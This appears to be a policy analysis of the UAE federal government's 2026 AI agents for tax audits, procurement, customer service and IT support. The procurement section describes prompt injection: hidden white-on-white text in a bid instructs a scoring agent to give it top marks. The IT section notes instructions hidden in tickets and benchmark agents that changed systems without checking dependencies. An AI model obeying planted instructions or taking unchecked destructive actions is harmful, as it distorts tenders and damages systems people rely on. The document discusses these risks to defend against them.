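The pilot has begun, as Gokulan reported in *UAE begins e-invoicing trial as companies prepare for major digital shift*. The ministry later moved the largest businesses' deadline for appointing a service provider from 31 July to 30 October 2026 but kept their January start date, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Ministry of Finance Revises eInvoicing Rules*.

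The government launched the tax auditing agent on 20 May, six weeks before the e-invoicing pilot. The agent therefore couldn't have had a regular supply of e-invoices at launch, and most businesses will not have to provide them until July 2027. If audits improve after that date, the improvement could come from the new data, the agent or both. To measure the agent's effect, the FTA would have to compare audits that used the agent with audits that had the same data but not the agent.

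The data will also have gaps. Businesses don't have to issue e-invoices for sales to consumers, so the data won't show whether a shop has reported all its takings. In October 2026 the ministry also excluded transactions between companies in the same tax group for 24 months from 1 January 2027, as Varghese reported in *UAE eases e-invoicing rules*. The same decision lets businesses store their invoice data abroad, as long as the FTA can get it on request.

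Under that decision, businesses also no longer have to notify the FTA within two business days when their invoicing system fails. If an agent looked for missing invoices, it might therefore mistake a technical fault for an attempt to hide sales. An auditor could clear this up by asking the business, but only if the FTA had a person check the agent's flag before acting on it.

E-invoices could also lead the FTA to reopen old cases, since the law allows a second audit of the same matter when new information might change the result. They could bring scrutiny to a company's customers as well. According to PwC, the FTA has been able to refuse a VAT deduction since January 2026 if the purchase was linked to tax evasion and the buyer knew or should have known. Software that traced invoices from one suspicious supplier might raise questions about many buyers, some of whom had no reason to suspect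 anything.

The FTA will have to control who else can use this information. Since April 2026, the rules on sharing tax information have required an agreement with the FTA that protects confidentiality and defines permitted uses, according to PwC's *Amendments to Tax Procedures Executive Regulations effective April 2026* (2026). Such an agreement could matter if the agent ran on a system shared with other federal entities, but officials have not said where it runs.

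### Why many flags could be wrong

Most taxpayers probably don't have a serious error in their returns, which makes it hard to select audits accurately. Even a system with a low error rate can flag more innocent taxpayers than guilty ones, because innocent taxpayers are so much more common.

Suppose that 4 per cent of the 743,000 corporate tax registrants have a serious error. A screening system catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. All three rates are invented, because the FTA appears to have published none for its own tools. The calculation goes as follows:

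1. Four per cent of 743,000 is 29,720 registrants with a serious error. The system catches 80 per cent of them, or 23,776, and misses 5,944.
2. The other 713,280 registrants have no serious error. The system wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, or 35,664.
3. The system flags 59,440 registrants in total. Only 23,776 of those flags, or 40 per cent, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of taxpayers with a serious error, *c* is the share of those errors the system catches and *f* is the share of other taxpayers it wrongly flags, then:

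share of flags that are right = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table shows what happens when one or two of the rates change. All of the rates are again invented.

| Taxpayers with an error | Errors caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 5% | 23,776 | 35,664 | 40% |
| 4% | 80% | 1% | 23,776 | 7,133 | 77% |
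| 4% | 60% | 1% | 17,832 | 7,133 | 71% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 5,944 | 36,779 | 14% |

When the false-flag rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the system finds just as many errors with about half as many flags. But a stricter system may miss more errors, as in the third row, where it catches 5,944 fewer than before. The FTA would have to decide whether sparing 28,531 taxpayers a mistaken flag was worth missing those errors. The last row shows that the same system does much worse when errors are rarer. A supplier could therefore test a system on taxpayers with many errors, report impressive results and still deliver a system whose flags were usually wrong in practice.

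The burden a wrong flag creates depends on how the FTA handles it. If an officer needs one hour to dismiss each one, the 35,664 wrong flags in the first row would take the FTA about 20 years of one person's working time. At a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, dismissing them would take about four years. If the system instead sent an audit notice for every flag, much of the work would fall on taxpayers, who would have to find records, answer questions and perhaps wait for refunds.

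The FTA could measure these rates for the real agent by auditing randomly chosen registrants. If it audits only the businesses that the agent flags, it learns how many flags were right but not how many errors the agent missed. Under the first set of invented rates, 1,000 random audits would find about 40 registrants with a serious error. The agent would have flagged about 32 of those, along with 48 of the other 960. With only 40 errors in the sample, the agent's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent, so the FTA would need a larger sample for a precise answer.

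The FTA could test whether the agent chooses audits better than FTA staff do by dividing similar cases at random between the two and comparing how much unpaid tax each group of audits finds. It should also count how many assessments it later reduces or withdraws. The number of objections to the disputes committee would be a poorer measure, because a taxpayer who can't pay the disputed tax in full can't object, even if the assessment is wrong.

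## The procurement agent and how federal entities buy

Officials said the procurement agent would support procurement teams by streamlining sourcing and optimising workflows, but they did not say which steps it works on. The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2023 On Procurement in the Federal Government* (2023) and the UAE Cabinet's more detailed regulations, *Cabinet Resolution No. (122) of 2024* (2024), show where software could help and where an employee has to decide. Neither covers the armed forces, construction projects or medicines, so some large purchases follow other rules.

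### From request to payment

Federal entities normally buy through the Digital Procurement Platform, the Ministry of Finance's online system for finding suppliers, running tenders, signing contracts and handling invoices. Independent federal authorities may use their own systems.

Suppose a ministry's training department needs new laptops. It sends a request to the ministry's procurement unit, which must first check the federal catalogue, a list of goods and services at prices the Ministry of Finance has already negotiated. If the catalogue has suitable laptops, the ministry must normally buy them there. It compares the suppliers' offers, chooses one and, after approval, issues a purchase order.

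If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the next step depends mainly on price. Under the Ministry of Finance's *دليل إجراءات المشتريات الرقمية للحكومة الاتحادية* (2024), a manual of digital purchasing procedures, a department could make a simple one-off purchase of up to AED 50,000 (about $13,600) without involving the procurement unit. Larger purchases generally went to tender. The ministry issued a new guide in February 2025, according to its *Ministry of Finance Launches the Procurement Federal Procedures Guide* (2025), so the limits may have changed.

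A public tender is open to every supplier that has registered on the system and passed its checks. A limited tender is open only to suppliers that have already shown they can do the work. An entity can also buy directly from one supplier, but it has to justify this in writing, and a lack of time caused by poor planning is not a valid reason.

For a tender, the entity must publish its evaluation criteria and their weights in advance and can't use any others. Suppliers get 15 business days to respond, which the entity can extend to 30. After the technical and financial evaluation, the entity may negotiate or hold a reverse auction, in which suppliers undercut each other online. The procurement unit then recommends a winner, and authorised employees approve the award.

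The paperwork after the award can take longer than the bidding. The entity has 10 business days to send a standard contract, the supplier has 15 to sign it, and the entity has another 15 to return its signed copy. These steps can take up to 40 business days, or about eight weeks, and using an agent to score bids faster would not shorten them.

When the laptops arrive, staff record the delivery and the supplier sends an invoice. The platform automatically compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check called a three-way match. The entity then pays by the deadline in the contract. Ordinary software can do this matching, so automation on the platform does not by itself indicate an AI agent.

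### Who may approve a purchase

The finance minister issues the delegation of authority matrix, which sets out who may approve each kind of purchasing decision and up to what amount. The head of each federal entity names the employees who hold these powers. A committee of the entity's own staff approves the largest awards. The 2024 manual required the committee's approval for contracts above AED 10 million (about $2.7 million) and for single-supplier purchases above AED 1 million.

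The same person can't start a purchase and approve it. Staff also can't split a purchase into smaller ones to stay below someone's approval limit.

The law defines the matrix as a document specifying "the employees authorised" to approve decisions, so an AI agent can't hold approval authority under the current wording, even for a small order. The government could amend the law, but an exemption would be quicker. The Cabinet can exempt an entity from any provision if the entity asks and gives reasons. Independent authorities can adopt their own matrix, using the ministry's version as a guide, but it is less clear whether they could authorise software in it.

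An agent could still weaken these controls without approving anything. Suppose it drafts the request, compares the suppliers, writes the recommendation and summarises the file for the manager who approves the purchase. Two employees have signed, as the rules require, but both have relied on the same system. If the agent overlooked a cheaper supplier at the start, the manager would be unlikely to notice.

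### What the agent could do

The regulations describe a "sourcing strategy" as a document setting out the purchasing method, timetable, evaluation criteria and risks for a particular purchase. Streamlining sourcing could mean helping to write this document, or it could cover everything up to the choice of supplier. Optimising workflows might mean sending each request to the right approver and chasing late replies. The table lists possible uses at each step, but officials have not confirmed any of them.

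| Step | What an agent could do | What staff would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Search the catalogue and draft a specification | Whether to buy |
| Tender | Draft the documents and group suppliers' questions | The criteria, their weights and the answers |
| Evaluation | Find missing documents and compare bids with the criteria | Which supplier to recommend |
| Award | Prepare the file and send it to the right person | Whether to approve the award |
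| Contract | Fill in the standard template and track deadlines | Whether to sign or change the terms |
| Payment | Explain why an invoice doesn't match an order | How to settle the difference |

Evaluation is the step where an agent could gain the most influence without a change in the law. The rules make the procurement unit responsible for recommending a winner, but they don't expressly require a person to score the bids. An entity could let an agent produce the scores and have staff approve the result. This would be assistive use on paper, but whether it was in practice would depend on whether anyone read the bids.

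### The platform's results

The Ministry of Finance introduced the platform in 2021 and has since published impressive figures for it. The latest are from the ministry's statement on its 2026 procurement award, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award at the World Procurement Awards*. Earlier figures are from the February 2025 announcement and the ministry's *Ministry of Finance Launches Expanded Digital Procurement Platform Catalogue* (2024).

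| Measure | February 2024 | February 2025 | 2026 award statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a catalogue purchase | From 60 days to 6 minutes | From 60 days to 6 minutes | From more than 60 days to less than 6 minutes |
| Suppliers | 230 in the catalogue | More than 300 in the catalogue; 5,800 registered | More than 17,000 |
| Savings | Not given | Not given | More than 30% of spending; more than AED 100 million in the first year |
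| Participation by small and medium-sized businesses | Not given | Not given | Up from 22% to 47% |

The procurement agent can't have produced the best-known of these results, the fall from 60 days to six minutes, because the ministry was already reporting it in February 2024, more than two years before the agent launched. The award statement does not describe what the platform's AI does or separate its effect from the catalogue's.

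The catalogue alone can explain most of the time saved. An official can order quickly because the ministry has already found the suppliers and agreed the prices, and the six-minute figure presumably excludes that work. It may also exclude comparing suppliers and getting the manager's approval. The figure does not measure how long a tender takes.

The meaning of the 75 per cent figure has also changed. In 2024, the ministry said that the catalogue had cut the *steps* in a purchase by 75 per cent, which roughly matches its claim that 11 steps had become three. In the 2026 statement, the figure is a cut in procurement *cycle times*. Both could be true, but cutting the steps by 75 per cent doesn't necessarily cut the time by as much.

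The savings are harder to interpret. If AED 100 million was about 30 per cent of the spending, the total was about AED 333 million (about $91 million), which is unlikely to be everything federal entities bought in a year. The ministry also doesn't say what it compared prices with. The 2024 manual allows several methods, including one for purchases with no earlier price, which compares the final price with the average first offer from all qualified suppliers.

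Suppose three suppliers offer AED 100,000, AED 120,000 and AED 140,000, and the entity negotiates a final price of AED 90,000. The official saving is 25 per cent, because it is measured against the average offer of AED 120,000. Measured against the lowest offer, the saving is only 10 per cent. The manual's target was a saving of more than 8 or 10 per cent, depending on the method, so a figure above 30 per cent needs more explanation than the ministry has given.

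Rule changes may explain much of the growth in suppliers and small businesses. The 2024 regulations prohibit entities from contracting with unregistered suppliers, which gives companies a strong reason to register. They also reserve 10 per cent of annual purchasing for small and medium-sized businesses and give those businesses a 10 per cent bonus when entities score their bids. The ministry links the rise in small-business participation to standards that favour local content, but it doesn't say whether "participation" means their share of suppliers, bids or spending.

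### How an agent could distort a competition

A supplier could cheat an agent that reads bids by hiding a sentence in its bid, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the agent to give the bid top marks. This is called prompt injection. It wouldn't work on a person, but AI models take in their instructions and the documents they read as the same kind of input, and can confuse the two.

Under the 2024 manual, technical quality counted for 45 per cent of the score for a service contract below AED 5 million, price for 30 per cent and the supplier's contribution to the local economy for 25 per cent. If hidden text raised a bid's technical mark from 70 to 90 out of 100, the bid's total would rise by nine points. An honest rival would need 30 more points on price to make up the difference.

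Entities can exclude a supplier for giving misleading information, and can blacklist one for at least five years for practices that undermine the integrity of a purchase. But staff have to find the hidden text first. They could have the agent score each bid twice, once as submitted and once with only the content a human reader can see, and investigate if the scores differ. This wouldn't stop a supplier from openly repeating the tender's criteria in flattering terms, which might raise an agent's score more than an experienced buyer's.

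Existing suppliers could also gain an advantage without doing anything wrong. The platform holds records of their past contracts and performance, and the evaluation criteria can include experience and reputation. An agent might treat a new company's lack of records as a weakness. The 2024 manual set a target for the ten largest suppliers to receive more than 35 per cent of an entity's spending. Buying more from fewer suppliers can lower prices, but an agent set up to meet that target could favour large incumbents.

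The regulations limit this by requiring a new competition once a contract has used up its permitted renewals. If the same supplier wins again, the entity has to justify the choice. This safeguard relies on a good justification taking some thought to write. An agent could produce a fluent one for every renewal, so approvers would need to check the facts behind it, such as whether other suppliers had a realistic chance to bid.

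Losing bidders may find it hard to challenge an agent's mistake. They can ask the entity why they lost, and the answer should cover the strengths and weaknesses of their bid. The entity has 10 business days to reply, but bidders have only five from the award decision to file a grievance with supporting documents, so they may have to argue their case before they know the reasons.

The grievance goes to a committee inside the same entity, which has five business days to decide. If the committee doesn't answer in time, the bidder loses, and the decision is final. The committee can ask an employee who had no part in the purchase to examine the records. For a bid scored by an agent, those records would have to include what the agent read, its instructions and the score it gave, not just an explanation it wrote afterwards.

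### Albania's Diella and how to measure an agent

Albania has made a much bolder claim for AI in procurement. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal.

The people who write a tender's criteria or configure the software can still take bribes, and they may be harder to catch than an official who picks the winner openly. This weakens the argument for such a system, which is that software can't be bribed. The UAE's matrix also specifies who approves an award and answers for it, which a ministerial title does not.

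The 2024 manual contains a useful starting point for measuring the UAE agent, because it set a target time for each stage of a tender:

| Stage | Target or minimum, in business days |
|---|---|
| Preparing the tender | 10 |
| Suppliers' response (set by the regulations) | 15 |
| Technical evaluation | 5 |
| Financial evaluation | 5 |
| Negotiation | 15 |
| Preparing the contract | 5 |
| Total, if each stage follows the last | 55 |

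If an agent halved the time for preparing the tender and for both evaluations, it would save 10 of the 55 days, or 18 per cent. The response period and the negotiation together take 30 days, and both depend on suppliers. Claims that an agent has made tenders several times faster would therefore need checking to see which stages the government had counted.

Speed is also easy to improve at the expense of quality. The ministry could ask experienced buyers to score a sample of bids without seeing the agent's scores, then publish how often the agent's scores would have produced a different winner. The test could include bids with hidden instructions for the agent. The final price, the number of bidders and the share of contracts going to new suppliers would show whether faster tenders were also better.

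### Rules for buying AI

Federal entities also use this process to buy AI systems, and have had guidelines for these purchases since at least January 2024. The ministry and the AI minister's office presented the guidelines at a workshop described in the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024). The full text of the guidelines is in the 2024 manual.

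Under the guidelines, entities should describe the problem they want to solve and let suppliers propose solutions. For instance, an entity that wants to answer staff questions faster should ask for that rather than for a chatbot. If the bids show that a solution without AI would work better, the entity should choose it. This advice is sensible but may be hard to follow, because under the April 2026 plan ministers and directors general are judged partly on how fast they adopt AI.

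A committee of AI specialists, preferably with five members, should assess the algorithms that suppliers propose. Entities can recruit them from the more than 400 graduates of a national AI training programme. The guidelines also tell entities to:

- ask suppliers what could go wrong and how they would deal with it
- check the system against data protection law and the national AI ethics policy
- consult the staff who will use it
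- buy in phases with measurable goals, starting with a trial where possible, and keep the right to cancel at any phase
- check the finished system against the contract

The guidelines set no minimum accuracy and don't require entities to publish test results. An entity could follow them and still disclose as little as officials have about the four agents. The law lets federal entities contract directly with companies wholly owned by the federal government or an emirate, as long as those companies do the work themselves. An entity could therefore buy an agent from a wholly state-owned AI company without a tender.

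The UAE Ministry of Finance's current *Federal Government Procurement Procedures Guide* lists "Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence" among its procurement principles. On 25 November 2026, the Cabinet went further and approved a dedicated section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies. The official account, in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, mentions the section in one sentence and doesn't describe its contents.

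The new section could usefully cover lock-in, which occurs when changing supplier becomes too difficult or expensive. The 2024 guidelines require AI systems to be easy to maintain and update, but they don't mention the cost of leaving a supplier. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) directs federal agencies to buy AI competitively and reduce the risk of lock-in. Two days after the Cabinet meeting, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the UAE had enlisted 17 partners for its own shift to AI. If entities build their agents around one partner's technology, later tenders may not be competitive even if the first one was.

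## The customer service and technical support agents

The customer happiness agent is meant for employees who answer calls from the public. It resembles FTAGPT, the FTA's chatbot for its own staff, more than Mira, the assistant the public is due to use for federal services from March 2027.

### One enquiry, step by step

Officials have promised only that the agent will give service staff "rapid access to vital information". Similar tools often draft a reply as well. If the agent did both, a call about e-invoicing might go like this:

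1. The owner of a business with annual revenue of AED 60 million calls the Ministry of Finance and asks for the deadline to appoint an e-invoicing service provider. Software turns the call into text.
2. The system searches the ministry's rules and guides for relevant passages. It may also look up the company's records.
3. An AI model uses the passages to write a short answer, ideally with a link to each one.
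4. The employee checks the draft against the rules, corrects it if necessary and replies.

The search could return an outdated rule. The ministry moved this deadline from 31 July to 30 October 2026, so a system that still held the first announcement could give a date three months too early. Both announcements are official, and the employee might not know about the newer one.

The system could also find a current rule that applies to someone else. Businesses with revenue below AED 50 million start e-invoicing on 1 July 2027, six months after larger ones. A good employee will ask about revenue if the caller doesn't mention it, but an AI model may guess which date applies.

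*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on customer support for a fictional bank with about 700 internal documents and found many mistakes of this kind. Unjustified assumptions and inefficient searches accounted for about 23 per cent of the failures analysed. In about another 4 per cent, the agent believed the customer without checking the records. For example, some agents accepted a customer's claim that the bank had approved a disputed payment when its system still listed the dispute as under review. Finding the right documents is only part of the job. Even with exactly the documents it needed, the best model completed only 40 per cent of the tasks, though newer models do better.

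The employee's check is the main protection against these mistakes, but it may weaken as the tool improves. After a hundred correct drafts, an employee with a caller waiting has little reason to check the next one against the rules. A manager could measure this by occasionally inserting a draft with a known mistake during training and counting how many employees notice it.

### The Ministry of Finance's call centre

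The UAE Ministry of Finance has published the most detailed results for AI in federal customer service. In July 2026 it reported that its call centre had beaten every target for the first half of the year after adding generative AI. The table compares those results with the same period in earlier years, using a ministry press release on the business news site Zawya and the ministry's *The Ministry of Finance has Achieved Exceptional Results in Customer Happiness* (2024).

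| Measure | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries resolved at first contact | Not given | 97.30% | 97.11% | 90% |
| Service quality | 88% | 90.92% | 92.41% | 80% |
| Customer happiness | 96% | 96.57% | 95.43% | 90% |
| Unanswered or abandoned calls | No more than 2% | 1.48% | 1.88% | No more than 5% |
| Average call | 4 min 30 s | 4 min 41 s | 4 min 35 s | 5 min |

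The call centre was already well ahead of these targets in 2025. Over the following year, service quality rose by 1.5 percentage points and the average call became six seconds shorter. But customer happiness fell by 1.1 points and the share of unanswered calls rose slightly. Service quality had improved by nearly three points the year before, so the latest rise may just continue an earlier trend.

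The 0.19-point fall in first-contact resolution is too small to matter. The centre answered 18,276 calls in 2025, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *The Ministry of Finance Call Centre Achieves Excellence in Customer Happiness* (2026). At that rate, the fall amounts to about 17 calls in half a year. The same statement gives a customer happiness target of 93 per cent for 2025, so the 2026 target, three points lower, was easier to meet.

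These results are not a clean comparison of a call centre with AI and one without it, because the ministry was already crediting AI for its results in the first half of 2025 and introduced a chatbot that year. If a chatbot answers the easy questions, staff get the harder ones, and their results could get worse even if their own AI tools are helping.

Demand may also have changed. The ministry reported that total requests fell from 35,157 in 2024 to 26,732 in 2025, which could have given staff more time for each caller. However, it had earlier reported 28,315 requests for the first half of 2025 alone, so it must have counted them differently. To isolate the effect of AI, the ministry would need a comparison group of employees who did the same work without the tool.

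A high resolution rate doesn't prove the answers were right. A business owner who received the old e-invoicing deadline would probably hang up satisfied and not call back. The ministry could check the answers by having someone compare a sample with the rules in force on the day of each call.

The ministry does not name the agent launched on 20 May in its account of the call centre's tools, and nothing connects these results to that agent. The closest match is a system that transcribes calls and gives employees feedback and guidance. Another tool analyses customers' words and tone of voice to judge their mood. Others serve customers directly, including one that uses PDF guides to answer questions and another that replies to enquiries at any hour.

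The agent could belong to the Ministry of Finance or to the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation, which also uses AI in its call centre. The AI has cut response times there by up to 90 per cent, according to Scene Now UAE's *New AI System Cuts UAE Government’s Call Centre Response Times by 90%*.

### A field study of AI help for support staff

Better evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large American software company, most of them based in the Philippines. During text chats, an AI tool suggested replies and linked to internal documents. Only the workers could see the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. This setup is very close to the official description of the customer happiness agent.

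The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. In any given month, some workers had the tool and others doing the same job didn't. The researchers compared how much each group's performance changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if a worker with the tool went from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved chats an hour while a similar colleague without it went from 2.0 to 2.1, the first worker would probably have improved by about 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect would be 0.3 chats an hour.

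On average, the tool increased the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15 per cent. In a 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a rise of 0.30 from 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, but the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly. Managers had chosen who got the tool first, which could have biased the results, but the effects on productivity were similar in a small randomised pilot.

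The least skilled fifth of workers gained the most, resolving 36 per cent more problems per hour. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained the model, so it probably passed on some of those workers' methods. During outages, workers who had used the tool for several months were still faster than before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

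The most skilled workers did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. They still followed more of the tool's suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have accepted an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply themselves. Employees in a UAE call centre could do the same.

A federal call centre might gain less than the software company did. The company's chats lasted about 40 minutes and staff resolved 82 per cent of them, whereas the Ministry of Finance's calls last less than five minutes and staff already resolve 97 per cent at first contact. But the company's tool used GPT-3, a much weaker model than those available in 2026. The ministry could measure the gain by giving the tool to randomly chosen employees first, and publish the results separately for new and experienced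 staff.

### From fault report to closed ticket

IT desks record each request as a "ticket". Atomicwork's *Introducing ITSMBench*, by a company that sells IT support software, gives the example of an employee who complains of a slow laptop. In fact, the security team has cut it off from the network after finding malware. The work has four stages:

1. **Sorting.** The desk judges how urgent the request is and sends it to the right team. AI models can already do this fairly accurately, according to *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on an AI system for resolving tickets.
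2. **Diagnosis.** A technician checks the laptop, its network access and the security alerts, and finds the malware.
3. **Repair.** The technician removes the malware, confirms that the laptop is clean and reconnects it.
4. **Closure.** The technician tests the laptop, records the cause and the changes, and closes both the employee's ticket and the related security alert.

An agent could help at any of these stages, and officials haven't said which ones the UAE's agent covers.

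The laptop example also shows why an agent shouldn't take a ticket literally. If the agent reconnected the laptop to the network to speed it up, it could spread the malware. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 200 network troubleshooting scenarios with unreliable tickets. When there was a real fault, the agents could find it even if the ticket blamed the wrong device, because the fault left evidence. But the researchers concluded that current agents can't treat a ticket as a hypothesis instead of an instruction.

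Real-world results are harder to find. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an agent that handled 153 IT support sessions in a company and took a median of 36.5 seconds to reach a diagnosis. In one case it traced an application's repeated crashes to another program using too much memory, then restarted a service. The researchers estimated that employees could resolve 82 per cent of cases without help from the IT desk. This figure is not a count of resolved cases, and the researchers had only medium confidence in more than half of it.

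### When an agent can change a system

An agent that only suggests fixes needs a person to carry them out. If it recommends restarting a server during the monthly payroll run, a technician who knows about the payroll can ignore the advice. An agent that can restart the server itself could stop salary payments before anyone notices the mistake.

Developers can control this through the tools they connect to the agent. *τ²-bench*, a customer service test described in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), separates tools that only read data from those that change it. In many of its tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request and change nothing.

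Access rights also increase the number of systems one mistake can affect. A technician who chooses the wrong security setting might notice after changing a few laptops, but an agent could apply it to thousands in minutes. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. Staff can quickly restart a service but may not be able to recover a deleted mailbox without a recent backup.

An agent with broad rights could also let employees get around the limits on their access. Someone who isn't allowed to open payroll files could ask the agent for access and invent a convincing reason. An attacker could hide instructions in a ticket or an attached file, as a supplier could in a bid. An agent without the right to grant access could still give bad advice, but it couldn't open the files.

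The safest approach is to give the agent only the rights it needs for each job. For example, it could unlock accounts by itself after checking the user's identity, but would need a technician's approval to delete data or change security settings. Rights that expire when the ticket closes would limit the damage from a mistake, and a log kept outside the agent's control would help staff trace what went wrong.

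These limits can slow repairs, because an agent that needs approval can't fix an overnight outage until someone is awake to give it. In Atomicwork's tests, some agents confidently changed things without checking what depended on them, and shut down something in use. Some worked out the right fix but left a note instead of carrying it out. The UAE government hasn't published what its agent may change or which changes need approval.

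### How agents perform in tests

Researchers usually test these agents in simulated offices, where mistakes do no harm. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results cover relatively simple airline customer service. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* comes from the project that produced Shi and colleagues' banking test. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* covers eight areas of office work, including customer service and IT support. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* tests only whether an agent can find the cause of an IT failure. Atomicwork's ITSMBench has 89 tasks in a simulated company with 42 applications.

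| Test | Best score | Leading model | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter |
| τ³-Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | 51.1% | Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| ITBench-AA | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Artificial Analysis |
| ITSMBench | 46.1% | Claude Opus 5 | Atomicwork |

The scores are from late November or early December 2026, except for ITSMBench's, which is undated. The tests use different tasks and scoring methods, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. None of the leading models is among the newest, and some newer ones might do better. The leaderboards don't include human staff, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show whether an agent is worse than an employee.

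Strict scoring partly explains the low results. In Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), the leading model passed 79 per cent of individual checks but completed only 51 per cent of whole tasks. In one task, the agent must mark two incidents as resolved but not closed, and it fails the whole task if it closes them. The distinction can matter in practice because a real IT desk might close a ticket only after the user confirms that the fix worked. IT service management was among the hardest areas, with a score of 28 per cent compared with 58 per cent for email.

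The top EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA score has barely moved since July, but the best ITBench-AA score has risen from below 50 per cent in May, when Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced the test. Different models also succeed at different tasks. Together, the models solved 73 of the 89 ITSMBench tasks at least once, but no single model solved all 73, and each passed fewer than half of its attempts.

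An agent that gets the right result in the wrong way is also a problem for a government. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks based mainly on US regulations. In one task, a bank's customer disputes a payment by phone, and the agent has to file the dispute and tell the customer to confirm it in writing. An agent that skips the second step files the dispute correctly but leaves out information the customer needs.

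Across all the tasks, the agents reached the right outcome in 69 per cent of runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 14 per cent. For government benefits, 118 of 140 runs had the right outcome, and only six of those also followed the process. The researchers did not test the strongest models available in late 2026, and they used an AI model for part of the grading. Its verdicts matched a human expert's in 88 per cent of the cases used to develop it. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but grading mistakes could not easily explain such a large gap between the two rates.

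Yu and colleagues also tested letting an agent submit a request itself instead of only preparing a draft for the customer to confirm. For GPT-5.4, the share of fully successful runs fell from 21 per cent to 1 per cent. Most of that fall came from rules about submission itself, and without them the difference was only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Requiring confirmation ensured that the customer had approved the request, but it did little to make the agent give the required notices or follow the rest of the process.

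## How the 50 per cent target is run and counted

Federal entities have until April 2028 to move half of their work to agentic AI. Al Gergawi's committee runs the project, and each entity converts its own services and operations. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, Sheikh Mansour also reviews progress through a group of ministers he chairs, which Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development.

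### How the government judges its officials

On 23 April Sheikh Mohammed said the government would assess ministers, directors general and whole entities during the two years. Dubai Media Office lists his four criteria: their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards, understanding of new technology and mastery of AI tools. An entity could do well on all four while its services became less accurate or harder to use. Officials do not appear to have published a scoring method or said what happens to a minister who scores poorly.

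The entities also do much of the measuring themselves. Dubai Media Office reported that, under the framework of 18 May, the minister or head of each entity leads a team that sets targets for the work and chooses indicators to evaluate it. Ministers may therefore influence the figures that the government uses to judge them.

The Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert at the same meeting, but the official account gives only four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Without the list, outsiders can't check how many of those services have been converted.

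### The 90-day round

In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs gave 50 federal entities 90 days to work on at least one service or operation each. WAM's report, in Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026), names three phases, and Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* explains them:

1. Exploration: the entity chooses a service or operation.
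2. Design: it works out how the new version should run from start to finish.
3. Implementation planning: it lists what the software must do and draws up a first plan for the work.

The ministry divided the project into two tracks, one for services to people and businesses and the other for entities' internal operations. Officials identified ten areas for the operations track, including staffing, purchasing, finance and administration, legislation, internal audit, IT support, media relations, building upkeep, and processes that entities share. The government had already launched agents for procurement and technical support in May, but the reports do not explain whether entities should use those agents or build their own.

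Officials discussed criteria for choosing operations, including the number of transactions and beneficiaries, the clarity of the procedures, the state of the data and the existing level of automation. They also considered the likely effect on quality, cost and satisfaction. These criteria can conflict. Work with clear procedures and good data is the easiest to convert, but ordinary software may already do it well. An entity with only 90 days has a strong reason to choose that work over a service with less clear procedures or worse data, where an agent could save people more time.

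News reports disagree on what each entity had to finish. In WAM's report, the last phase is a plan. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* that each entity was expected to launch at least one service or operation. Middle East AI News wrote in one place that entities had to "begin implementing" a service and in another that they had to complete a full launch. Virgin Radio Dubai reported that each entity had to select a service or process "for implementation within 90 days", but the 90 days could be the deadline for the selection or for the launch.

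Sheikh Mansour's council reviewed the project's timetable and tracks on 1 July, but Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026) gives no figures from that meeting. The 90 days ended on 8 September, if counted from WAM's report of 10 June.

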